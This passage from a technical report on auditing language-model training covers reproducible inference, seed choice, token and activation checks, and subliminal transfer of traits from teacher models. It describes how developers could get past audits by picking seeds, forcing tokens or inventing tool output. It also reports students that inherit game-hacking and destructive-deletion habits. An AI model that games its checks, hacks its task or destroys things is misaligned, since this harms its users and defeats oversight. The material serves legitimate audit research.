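In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, until they reached Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

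The company then replaced some of the model's kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, with batch-invariant ones. When summing over 1,000 earlier tokens, for example, the new method always splits them into groups of 256, 256, 256 and 232, however busy the server is. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant version, which the company cut to 42 by improving one of the kernels.

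LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on this work, and vLLM later added a similar one. These modes are slow because they use one conservative kernel for each operation, regardless of load. Xin and colleagues found that they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the same programs with ordinary settings.

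Their own system, Detent (November 2026), took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, but outputs can still vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel and fixes them before serving begins. It spends several minutes finding good values for the expected workload.

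Xin and colleagues also tested it on seeded rollouts for school mathematics problems, the kind of text an auditor would want to regenerate. They replayed 512 rollouts from each of three models in different batches, and every one matched bit for bit.

| Model | GPUs | Exact replays | Speed relative to ordinary settings | Speed relative to SGLang's deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 512 of 512 | 92% | 115% |
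| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 512 of 512 | 84% | 127% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4 | 512 of 512 | 87% | 135% |

In SGLang's deterministic mode, seeded rollouts stayed the same when every request in the batch used the same sampling method, but changed in all 20 tests where one other request used a different method. An auditor should therefore rerun some rollouts in different batches rather than rely on a declaration that deterministic mode was on.

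With ordinary settings, a training program that recalculated the probabilities of the policy's tokens exactly matched the original figures for only 1.0 to 47.7% of the tokens. An auditor checking logged probabilities under these settings therefore can't require exact equality, although a mismatch doesn't mean that the token itself would have been different. With Detent, and a training program that used the same kernels and settings, every figure matched.

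Developers have their own reason to want exact regeneration. The training algorithm assumes that the probabilities it calculates are the ones the policy sampled from, and even small mismatches can ruin a training run. In one test, the reward under ordinary settings fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent, the run stayed stable and its reward reached 0.843.

A run the size of Beam's would still need considerable extra compute. If generation takes 240,000 GPU-days on ordinary settings, running at 84 to 92% of normal speed adds roughly 20,000 to 50,000 more. The auditor needs far less. At 100 million rollouts, each takes about three and a half GPU-minutes, so regenerating 300 random ones would take about 17 GPU-hours. The real figure would be higher, because a GPU is less efficient when it processes only one rollout at a time, and the auditor also has to load the checkpoint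 that generated each one.

Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, meaning the same model, software version, type and number of GPUs, and fixed values. When Xin and colleagues tuned those values for a different load, the text could change. The developer's declaration therefore has to include the values, and a developer who changes them during a run has to log when. Xin and colleagues haven't yet applied Detent to agentic training. Their mathematics rollouts didn't involve live tools, which can return different results on the second run even if the model does exactly the same thing.

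### Open-1B

Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn released in September 2026, shows what reproducibility across different hardware requires. Anyone can repeat any step of its pretraining on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get exactly the same bits. Donaghy and colleagues made this possible by fixing the order of every addition, including those between machines, and making every chip round in the same way. Where chips differ, the most limited one determines how all of them must behave. For example, Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so the other chips must too.

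The order of the training text also had to be independent of the hardware. A seed and the list of source files determine a single sequence of text blocks, and the GPUs take blocks from it in turn. With 48 GPUs, GPU number 5 takes blocks 5, 53, 101 and so on. A single GPU would receive the same blocks in the same order. Faults split the run into seven segments, each restarting from a saved checkpoint. The developers could compare hashes from the repeated steps to confirm that the system had resumed correctly.

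Donaghy and colleagues report that their reproducible software was about five times slower than optimised software. On 48 GPUs, it processed 217,500 tokens per second, compared with 1.136 million for a standard version of the same model. On a single machine with eight GPUs, it was 6.8 times slower. Open-1B did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which narrowed the gap. With the 16-bit numbers that the standard version used, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower on one machine. These figures exclude the time spent hashing the model's full state at each step, which took about six of the 28 seconds in a typical step.

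One H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step, based on the speed measured on eight GPUs. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, so an auditor may have to replay up to 100 steps to reach a particular one. Replaying 100 steps would take one GPU about a day, and repeating all 80,957 would take it around two and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to certify separate steps.

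Exact results also make disputes easier to settle. Srivastava and colleagues describe a method for an auditor who repeats a whole run and gets different final weights. The two sides compare hashes at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B's, they would find the step where they diverged after at most 17 comparisons, and a judge would then have to repeat only that step.

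Open-1B, however, trained on a fixed corpus drawn from four public datasets with about 450 billion tokens in total, so an auditor can read each batch from a disk. In reinforcement learning, the auditor would have to generate the batch as well. If reproducible generation also took five times as much compute, a run the size of Beam's would need 1.2 million GPU-days for its rollouts instead of 240,000. This is a rough guess, because generation uses a GPU differently from training. For now, an auditor who wants an exact match on a large run will probably need the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer.

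### Who chooses the seed

An exact match is much weaker evidence if the developer chose the seed, because the developer could try many seeds and declare only the one whose batch it liked best. How much the developer gains depends on what each seed controls. Suppose 1% of the policy's answers have some property the developer wants, such as an unusual turn of phrase. If the developer can choose a seed for each answer, it needs about 100 attempts to get one with that property, and it can fill all 4,096 places in the batch this way. If one seed determines the whole batch, an average batch contains about 41 such answers, and the best of 1,000 batches would contain only a little over 60. The draws for all rollouts in a step should therefore come from one seed.

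Trying seeds is much cheaper when they only select the questions. The developer doesn't have to run the model at all, and a computer can search through billions of seeds for a convenient selection. Jaghouar and colleagues give the exact rule that INTELLECT-2 used to assign questions to volunteers:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}$$

If a volunteer's address were 7,001 (real ones are much longer), the seed for its first batch at step 12 would be 84,012, and the seed for the next batch would be 84,013. The count rises only when the volunteer submits a batch, so the volunteer can't discard a hard set of questions and move on to the next.

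The rule is simple and leaves the volunteer little choice, but its seeds are predictable. A volunteer could work out its questions for future steps and take a break when the questions look hard. It might also be able to try several addresses before joining. These weaknesses would matter more for the tutor, whose developer controls the whole run and could plan it around seeds it knew in advance.

Open-1B's developers used the seed 42 for everything. Programmers often choose this number as a joke, so it gives little reason to suspect that the developers tried several seeds and picked the one they preferred. But the random numbers depend on more than the seed. Open-1B's software combines the seed with the name of each data source to decide the order of that source's files, so a developer could change the order by renaming the source, without changing the seed.

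Hashing the developer's own files has a similar problem. The seed formula from Choi and colleagues includes a 32-bit number that the developer picks from about 4.3 billion possible values, so the developer can try several seeds before training starts. The formula still guards against invented training histories.

A random number from the auditor prevents this if it arrives after the developer has committed to the code, prompts and checkpoint. Both sides can instead use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. They have to choose beforehand which published number to use, because otherwise the developer could wait for one it likes. With a beacon, a second auditor can check the seed without trusting the first.

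Restarts also need a rule, because a developer could blame a fault for any batch it wanted to replace. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could keep restarting generation until it gets a convenient result, and they want auditable limits on retries. If the restarted step reuses the same checkpoint and seed, an exactly reproducible system will generate the same batch again, so the developer gains nothing by falsely reporting a crash. On an ordinary system, the new batch can differ even with the same seed, which gives the developer another attempt.

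A step can use one seed and still give each request different random draws. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) explains that a developer can easily give every request the same draws by accident in vLLM. If one set of sampling options with a seed applies to a list of prompts, every request starts its own generator from that seed and gets the same sequence of draws. A developer who sent the tutor the same question as 16 separate requests could then get 16 identical answers, and the model would learn nothing from them.

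Liu and Han studied models trained repeatedly on their own text under such a seed. They measured variety as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. When all requests shared one seed that was reused in every round, variety for one small model fell from 0.98 to 0.15 after three rounds of training. By then, a single phrase appeared in nearly every sample. When each request had its own seed, variety stayed above 0.99, even if the same seeds were reused in every round. Calculating each random draw from the step's seed, the rollout number and the token's position has the same effect as separate seeds, and an auditor still needs only one seed per step to reproduce every draw.

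## Checking text when exact regeneration fails

An auditor can't always get the same GPUs and software that the developer used. Without them, rerunning checkpoint 211 may give different text even if the developer's record is accurate. The auditor then needs a check that tolerates small numerical differences but still rejects text written by another model.

Rerunning the policy and comparing the two texts doesn't work. Suppose the policy was uncertain about 1,000 of the tokens in a rollout, and the auditor's machine picks the logged token with probability 0.986 each time, independently. The chance of reproducing the whole text is

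$$0.986^{1000} \approx 0.00000075$$

or less than one in a million. Counting how many tokens the two texts share doesn't help much either. After the first difference the rerun continues from other words, and it may reach the right answer by another route.

In a token check, the auditor gives its model the prompt and the logged text instead of having it generate new text. At each position, the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the prompt and the logged tokens so far, and the auditor works out which token the random draw for that position would have selected. If this isn't the logged token, the auditor counts one mismatch and continues from the logged token, so an early mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. In the example, 986 of the 1,000 tokens would match, give or take four.

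The check is also faster than regeneration, because the model can process all the logged tokens together. Karvonen and colleagues report that it is three to five times faster in practice. Regenerating 300 rollouts from a run like Beam's would take about 17 GPU-hours, so checking them would take between three and six GPU-hours.

### Gumbel-max sampling

The number of mismatches depends on how the software turns a random draw into a token. The method that lays the probabilities along a line is sensitive to rounding, because tiny errors on thousands of unlikely tokens can add up and move the boundary between two likely tokens.

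Gumbel-max sampling, which vLLM uses, avoids this. A language model first gives every possible token a raw score, which the software would normally convert into a probability. Gumbel-max adds separate random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{pick} = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + G_v), \qquad G_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the score of token $v$, and $u_v$ is a random draw between 0 and 1. With three possible tokens, the calculation might be:

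| Token | Score | Probability | Draw | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 2.0 | 57% | 0.405 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| then | 1.5 | 35% | 0.666 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| thus | 0.0 | 8% | 0.259 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The sampler picks "then", although "so" was more probable. With noise of this form, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

Suppose the auditor's GPU computes each score with an error of up to 0.02. In the worst case, "then" drops to 2.38 and "so" rises to 2.12, but "then" still has the higher total. The pick can change only when the two highest totals are within 0.04 of each other, twice the largest error. In tests by Fanucci and El Hassani, two honest machines disagreed on 1.6% of uncertain tokens with Gumbel-max and 3.7% with the line method.

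The totals also show how bad a mismatch is, measured by the gap between the highest total and the logged token's total. If the log had "so" here, the gap would be 0.3, and for "thus" it would be 2.7. Rounding usually produces small gaps, so a large one needs another explanation.

### Checking internal activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its token scores, instead of tokens. Every 32 tokens, the machine generating the text takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs their positions and values into 258 bytes. The check uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. The auditor later runs the declared model over the text and compares its activations with the saved ones.

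A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The auditor accepts the text if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas of the others are close. Ong and colleagues tested two types of GPU and several implementations of the same calculations, and found at most 28 differing exponents in honest cases. When a different model had written the text, at least 125 differed. When hidden instructions had been added to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even if the addition was a short instruction to praise tacos.

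The saved activations take up about 8 bytes per token, or 81 terabytes for a run of 10 trillion tokens, which is twice the size of the text. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later version that uses 4 bytes per token and adjusts its tolerances for different hardware. Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations with a random projection, which needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

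Matching activations don't show that the model chose the tokens, a weakness Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could have another model write a shell session, run checkpoint 211 over the finished text, and save the activations. The check would pass because the activations would be genuine.

INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC on its volunteers' rollouts, which slowed generation by about 1%, and added a separate check for text written by a smaller model. The large model gives almost no probability to an unusually high number of tokens in such text. Jaghouar and colleagues also worried that volunteers would end answers early to save work, so they required each answer to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.

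That last rule may be too strict for other kinds of text. Fanucci and El Hassani found honest answers to instruction-following tasks whose end marker had a probability below one in a million. They instead limited the gap at the end marker, which accounts for the draw that selected the marker.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR (Karvonen et al., November 2025) checks tokens using the gaps. The auditor caps the largest gaps, then averages all the gaps over many tokens. This requires only the text, the model, the sampling settings and the seed, so the developer doesn't have to save any activations.

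The researchers tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. The honest runs differed only in hardware and software, while each altered run had one deliberate change. One such change was quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. A quantized model needs fewer resources to run, but its probabilities shift.

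They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC is the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered run gets a worse score than a batch from an honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For the 30-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, the AUC was 0.978 with batches of 100 tokens and 0.9993 with batches of 300.

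Ordinary AUC gives equal weight to tolerances that would flag half of all honest text, which no auditor would use. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also calculated it for tolerances with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. On this stricter measure, the results for the same model were:

| Change | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
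| 8-bit cache | 0.587 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Storing the cache at 8-bit precision changes the output very little, so the test needs thousands of tokens to detect it. The test didn't detect the temperature change at all on this model, although it did when both sides used the same hardware and software. A slightly raised temperature wouldn't matter much to the tutor's auditor.

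A wrong seed matters because the developer may have generated many answers and kept its favourite. The policy would have written that answer, but with random draws other than the ones the seed gives, so the check would detect the mismatch within a few hundred tokens.

On the two smaller models, 76 to 79% of tokens still matched under the wrong seed, because most tokens are nearly certain to be chosen whatever the random draw. Fanucci and El Hassani leave out every position where one token has a probability of 0.99 or more, so their match rates look lower than those of Karvonen and colleagues for equally honest text.

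### A run with 161 untrusted accounts

In *Gumbel Substitution* (November 2026), Fanucci and El Hassani describe a 158-update training run that used a token check throughout. Strangers with 161 accounts generated the 15.75 billion tokens of rollouts on their own GPUs and received payment for each matching token. A hash fixed the noise for every position, and the software produced identical noise on three types of GPU and an ordinary processor. The trainer had to run the 9-billion-parameter model over each rollout anyway, so checking the tokens added almost no computation.

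The trainer's pick differed from the stranger's token for 1.21% of the tokens, and in those cases the policy learned from the trainer's pick. To replay these updates, an auditor would need the substituted tokens as well as the rollout log, which doesn't contain them.

Before the run, the researchers measured match rates in the laboratory:

| How the text was generated | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Honest, with a 32-bit output layer | 0.994 |
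| Honest, with a 16-bit output layer | 0.986 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.985 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.963 to 0.970 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.854 to 0.856 |

The 8-bit cache went undetected, with an AUC of 0.55 for single rollouts. Results from honest machines of different types already differed by 0.0006, about as much as the cache changed them. Karvonen and colleagues detected such a cache, but they used the size of the gaps and pooled up to 10,000 tokens. Missing the cache matters little to an auditor, because the text is almost the same as what the declared model would have produced.

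Telling neighbouring checkpoints apart matters more in an audit of training. In a test with older checkpoints, the match rate was 0.987 for the current checkpoint, 0.983 for the one before, 0.970 for the one four updates back and 0.949 for the one eight updates back. With 10,000 uncertain tokens, chance changes the rate by only about 0.001, so an auditor could distinguish checkpoint 210 from 211. From one short answer, the auditor could tell only that the text came from a checkpoint near those two.

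In the real run, the average match rate was 0.979. One machine that was either broken or run dishonestly produced rollouts with rates as low as 0.58 early in the run, and the system rejected them. On mathematics, the machines' rates clustered near the laboratory values, which suggests what precision they were using even though it was almost never declared. One cluster, at 0.955, remains unexplained.

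The rate also fell during training on agentic tasks and instruction following, from 0.985 to between 0.95 and 0.97, and Fanucci and El Hassani haven't established why. An auditor who set the tolerance using algebra might therefore flag genuine agentic rollouts.

### Setting the tolerance

To choose a tolerance, an auditor can generate text with the declared model on trusted machines, check it in the usual way, and see how much honest results vary. A looser tolerance means fewer false alarms but more missed changes. Suppose an answer has 100 uncertain tokens that match independently, with rates of 0.986 for an honest machine, 0.967 for 8-bit weights and 0.855 for 4-bit weights. Then the results are:

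| Lowest match rate accepted | Honest answers rejected | 8-bit answers accepted | 4-bit answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 17% | 35% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 89% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | Under 0.0001% | 99.9% | 13% |

Longer answers make it easier to separate honest rollouts from 4-bit ones. In Fanucci and El Hassani's laboratory tests, a limit of 0.95 excluded every 4-bit rollout and kept every honest one from the current checkpoint. They lowered the limit to 0.90 for the real run because honest machines using older checkpoints were failing. An auditor who knows which checkpoint generated each token could keep the stricter limit.

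The tolerance also depends on which machines the auditor treats as honest. Karvonen and colleagues found that, on the 30-billion-parameter model, one widely used program differed from their reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. An auditor who accepts that program as honest must therefore set a tolerance wide enough to accept the cache too. It may be easier to require the developer to name its software and then run the audit with that software.

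Pooling many rollouts makes small changes visible but can hide a few bad rollouts. If a 4-bit model wrote one rollout in 100, the pooled match rate would fall only from 0.986 to about 0.985. Fanucci and El Hassani therefore set limits for single rollouts and for groups of 16.

Tampering with a few important tokens may also barely change the match rate. Suppose the developer forces the tutor's policy to begin an answer with five tokens that open a shell command, then lets it continue freely. Because the check uses the logged text as context, everything after those five tokens may match. Over 1,000 uncertain tokens, the match rate drops by about 0.005.

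The largest gap is better evidence in this case. A token the policy would pick one time in a million typically has a gap of about 14. In one calibration test, the largest gap in any honest rollout from the current checkpoint was 0.191. The real run allowed gaps of up to 8, again to accommodate older checkpoints, so a forced token with a probability of one in 100 would usually pass the check.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated bug that picked one of the two most probable tokens at random 1% of the time. On the 30-billion-parameter model, they could not detect the bug from the average gap, but they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the most extreme gaps. An auditor should therefore check both the average and the extremes, which takes little extra work once the gaps are available.

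Some false alarms come from bugs, and allowing for rounding differences won't prevent them. The first version of Fanucci and El Hassani's software lost its place in the noise sequence whenever a GPU ran short of memory and paused a request. The error affected 47.5% of honest rollouts on one type of card and 21.5% on another with more memory. Before accusing a developer, an auditor should check whether the mismatches begin at a particular token, as they would after such a pause.

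### When there is no shared seed

Many developers won't have recorded their seeds. Without the seeds, the auditor can only test whether the logged text looks like a typical sample from the declared model.

The simplest test averages the probabilities the model gives to the logged tokens. It needs one pass over the text, but a cheater can defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average matched the honest model's, the test did little better than guessing, though Token-DiFR still detected the change.

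*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of answers to the same prompts, one from the model under test and one from a trusted copy. The test counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. If answers resemble others in their own collection more than they resemble answers in the other collection, the models probably differ. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, and testing each service cost less than a dollar.

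In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on computer code for 42 updates, and the test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Secret training on software repair might therefore be detectable from the tutor's ordinary mathematics answers, provided the auditor has a trusted copy of the tutor from before that training.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that works when a log contains only one answer to each prompt. The auditor has the trusted model write 100 answers to the same prompt, then ranks the logged answer among them by how unlikely its tokens are. If the trusted model wrote the logged answer, every rank is equally likely. Too many high or low ranks over 100 prompts suggest that a different model wrote the logged answers.

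This test could detect fine-tuning on 500 examples after one pass through them. But for two of the three models, it flagged 8-bit versions only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. It also takes a lot of computation, since the auditor has to generate 10,000 answers to check 100.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model from its output alone, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier tests that do the same. They look for prompts where the two most probable first tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change to the model can change which one it outputs. To find these prompts, they send each candidate three times at the lowest temperature and see whether the answer varies. The test requires a live model, so it can't check an old log. It could show whether a model on someone else's server has changed since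 the developer last used it.

None of these tests replaces a shared seed, because even if a developer keeps only selected answers, the declared model still wrote each one. Crude selection might shift the overall pattern enough for a distribution test to detect, but subtle selection probably wouldn't.

### Whether the prompt was the declared one

Every check here starts from a prompt that the developer supplies. If the policy's prompt included an instruction to use a shell and the developer deleted that instruction from the log, the text would probably fail the check, as text did in the TOPLOC tests with hidden instructions. Ong and colleagues warn that smaller changes to a prompt are much harder to detect.

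If the developer leaves the shell instruction in the log, the check passes, because the declared checkpoint did write that text from that prompt. The auditor has to compare the prompt with the declaration separately, as INTELLECT-2's organisers did when they used the seed to recompute which questions were chosen.

The match rate is even less useful for determining the text's purpose. A worked algebra solution gets the same match rate whether the developer used it to train a tutor or to train an agent in mathematics. In an agentic rollout, the check also skips tool replies, because the policy didn't write them. A developer could invent the output of a shell command, and the tokens the policy generated in response would still match.

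## Teacher models

A student model can pick up traits from its teacher through text that has nothing to do with those traits. Even if a token check confirms that the declared teacher wrote the tutor's worked solutions, and an auditor reads them and finds only algebra, the solutions may still pass on the teacher's traits.

### Learning to like cats from lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the main experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student. They used a system prompt to instruct the teacher to love cats, then gave it a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and asked it to continue the list. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned the student on the rest, without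 the system prompt. After training on 25,800 replies, one student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal by itself, so researchers usually train a control student on numbers that the same model generated without the special prompt. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) count only the increase over this control. They also describe a second control from Cloud and colleagues, who shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's replies. The student still saw the same numbers, but the transfer dropped sharply, which suggested that the signal was in the sequences.

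Tang and colleagues got a different result with smaller models. They replaced every number in the replies with a random one, preserving only how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. Between 40 and 92% of the transfer survived in models with 160 million parameters, and between 5 and 36% in a family of 1-billion-parameter models. A slight preference for certain numbers is therefore sometimes enough for some transfer. An auditor could measure that preference but would have no way of knowing that it was linked to cats.

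### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\delta$. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs change by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student trains to match those outputs with a squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$, its first update is

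$$u = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \cdot u = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and usually points partly in the same direction. This holds for inputs about anything, including numbers.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem is a local result, so it covers the first step near the shared starting point but doesn't guarantee the same effect over a whole training run. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) raises the same problem, because after the first step the student's weights are no longer the ones the theorem assumes.

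If the two models start from different weights, the argument doesn't apply, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But in the experiments by Tang and colleagues, different starting weights weakened the effect without removing it. When teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of treated students gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though the largest gain in that group was 61 points. A teacher from an unrelated family therefore gives an auditor some evidence against transfer, but not proof that none occurred.

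### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the add-on can be. In their tests, transfer peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

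Feng and colleagues later traced the peak to the use of one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most. Training all the weights also worked but took far more data, with almost no effect at 25,800 examples and a strong one at 500,000. At higher ranks, repeating 10,000 examples 40 times was no substitute for new ones. They recommend that audits of synthetic data consider how the developer will use it, since the same data can be nearly harmless under some training settings but not others.

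Nief and colleagues also found that the result depends on the prompt. One student, trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 13% when tested with no system prompt. An auditor who tests the finished tutor should therefore include the exact system prompts from its training.

### Can harmless text pass on agentic habits?

Perhaps only simple traits, such as a favourite animal, transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in one direction. The student mostly learns a similar vector. Of the 16 animals they tried on one model, four had vectors that couldn't change the untrained model's answers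 at all, and none of those four preferences transferred. A single vector would probably not be enough to teach a model a complex skill such as repairing software.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits. A student from a different base model got no better at counting letters, but students that shared their teacher's base model partly picked up all three traits in the table:

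| Trait of the teacher | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the untrained model |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | Lists of numbers | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% for prompts with male names |
| Cheats at chess | Lists of numbers | Nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% for the untrained model |

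The best system prompt tested raised letter-counting accuracy to only 29.8%, while a steering vector built for the task reached 48.8%. Subliminal learning can therefore transmit more than a simple preference, although every student fell well short of its teacher.

The chess experiment gives direct evidence on whether agentic habits pass from teacher to student. The model plays against a chess program for up to 100 steps and can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to hack, had it write 100,000 lists of numbers, and trained three students on them. The students tried to hack in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50% of their games. Control students, trained on numbers from the unsteered model or from models steered at random, tried in at most 7.3%.

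This result has two limits. First, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the written numbers. The French rule also passed through written numbers alone, but this required 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate never rose above 17%. Second, the base model could already use tools and sometimes cheated without extra training. The numbers changed how often it cheated, but none of these experiments shows a model learning to use tools from numbers or algebra.

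The risk for the tutor is greatest if its starting model can already act as an agent, because training on algebra from an agentic teacher might then strengthen habits that the developer never mentioned. The same training is much less likely to teach software engineering to a model with no agentic skills.

Agentic text can also pass on a teacher's habits, even after filtering. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, researchers gave a teacher a preference for deleting things and trained students only on its records of safe tasks. In a test where the students' commands took effect, 33.9% of episodes ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model and 11.2% for a control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format. A second model checked 1,200 of the training records for signs of destruction and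 removed only one, and the transfer didn't fall. But students didn't inherit the habit when their teacher had learned to delete only after a trigger phrase.

### What to declare about a teacher

The developer should therefore declare which model was the teacher and how it was trained, even if all its output looks harmless. A hash of the weights isn't enough, because a teacher's behavior can be changed without altering them. The teacher with a preference for cats was an ordinary public model with an unusual system prompt. The chess teacher's weights were also unaltered, and its prompts contained only requests for numbers. Its behavior was changed by adding a vector to one layer while the model ran, so the declaration has to cover any such intervention. A token check against the unsteered model might reveal the added vector, given enough text.

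Testing a teacher's behaviour doesn't reliably show what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues taught teachers to prefer bears by training them on documents that stated the preference. When those statements came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as the preference it expresses.

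For each of the tutor's teachers, the declaration should name the base model, the later training stages and their data. A teacher may have had its own teacher, so this history could be long, but the auditor could reasonably stop at a public model that it already accepts. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* also recommends testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, where a hidden preference can show.

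### When the teacher grades the student's text

In on-policy distillation, which Beam's late stage used, the student model writes the text and the teachers grade it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and instruction following, then using more than ten of them as teachers to combine their abilities in one student.

For each attempt by the student, a teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

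$$L = \sum_i w_i \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q_i(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the student's probability for token $v$, $q_i(v)$ is teacher $i$'s, and $w_i$ is the weight given to that teacher. The formula shows the loss at one position. With a single teacher and three possible tokens, the numbers might be:

| Token | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| so | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| then | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| thus | 0.1 | 0.1 |

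The loss is $0.6 \ln 3 + 0.3 \ln \tfrac{3}{7} + 0 \approx 0.40$. If the student wrote "so", the log will contain "so", but the update makes "so" less probable and "then" more probable. The training signal is the teacher's probability distribution, which the auditor can't find in the text.

Using only the teacher's probability for the token that the student wrote takes less compute, but it gives noisier updates and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek chose the full vocabulary.

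In the tutor example, a teacher could raise the probability of starting a shell command at many points in an algebra solution without any command appearing in the log. If the student learned this, it would eventually start writing shell commands itself, and these would be visible in later text. But the developer could stop training before then, or the student might write them only when a prompt mentions a shell.

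In a similar test, Tang and colleagues screened the students' text for the chosen animal and related words, but the preference still passed from teacher to student. Words related to the animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the untuned model's. When teacher and student shared a base model, leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it. Using different base models gave little protection, since the preference passed in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried.

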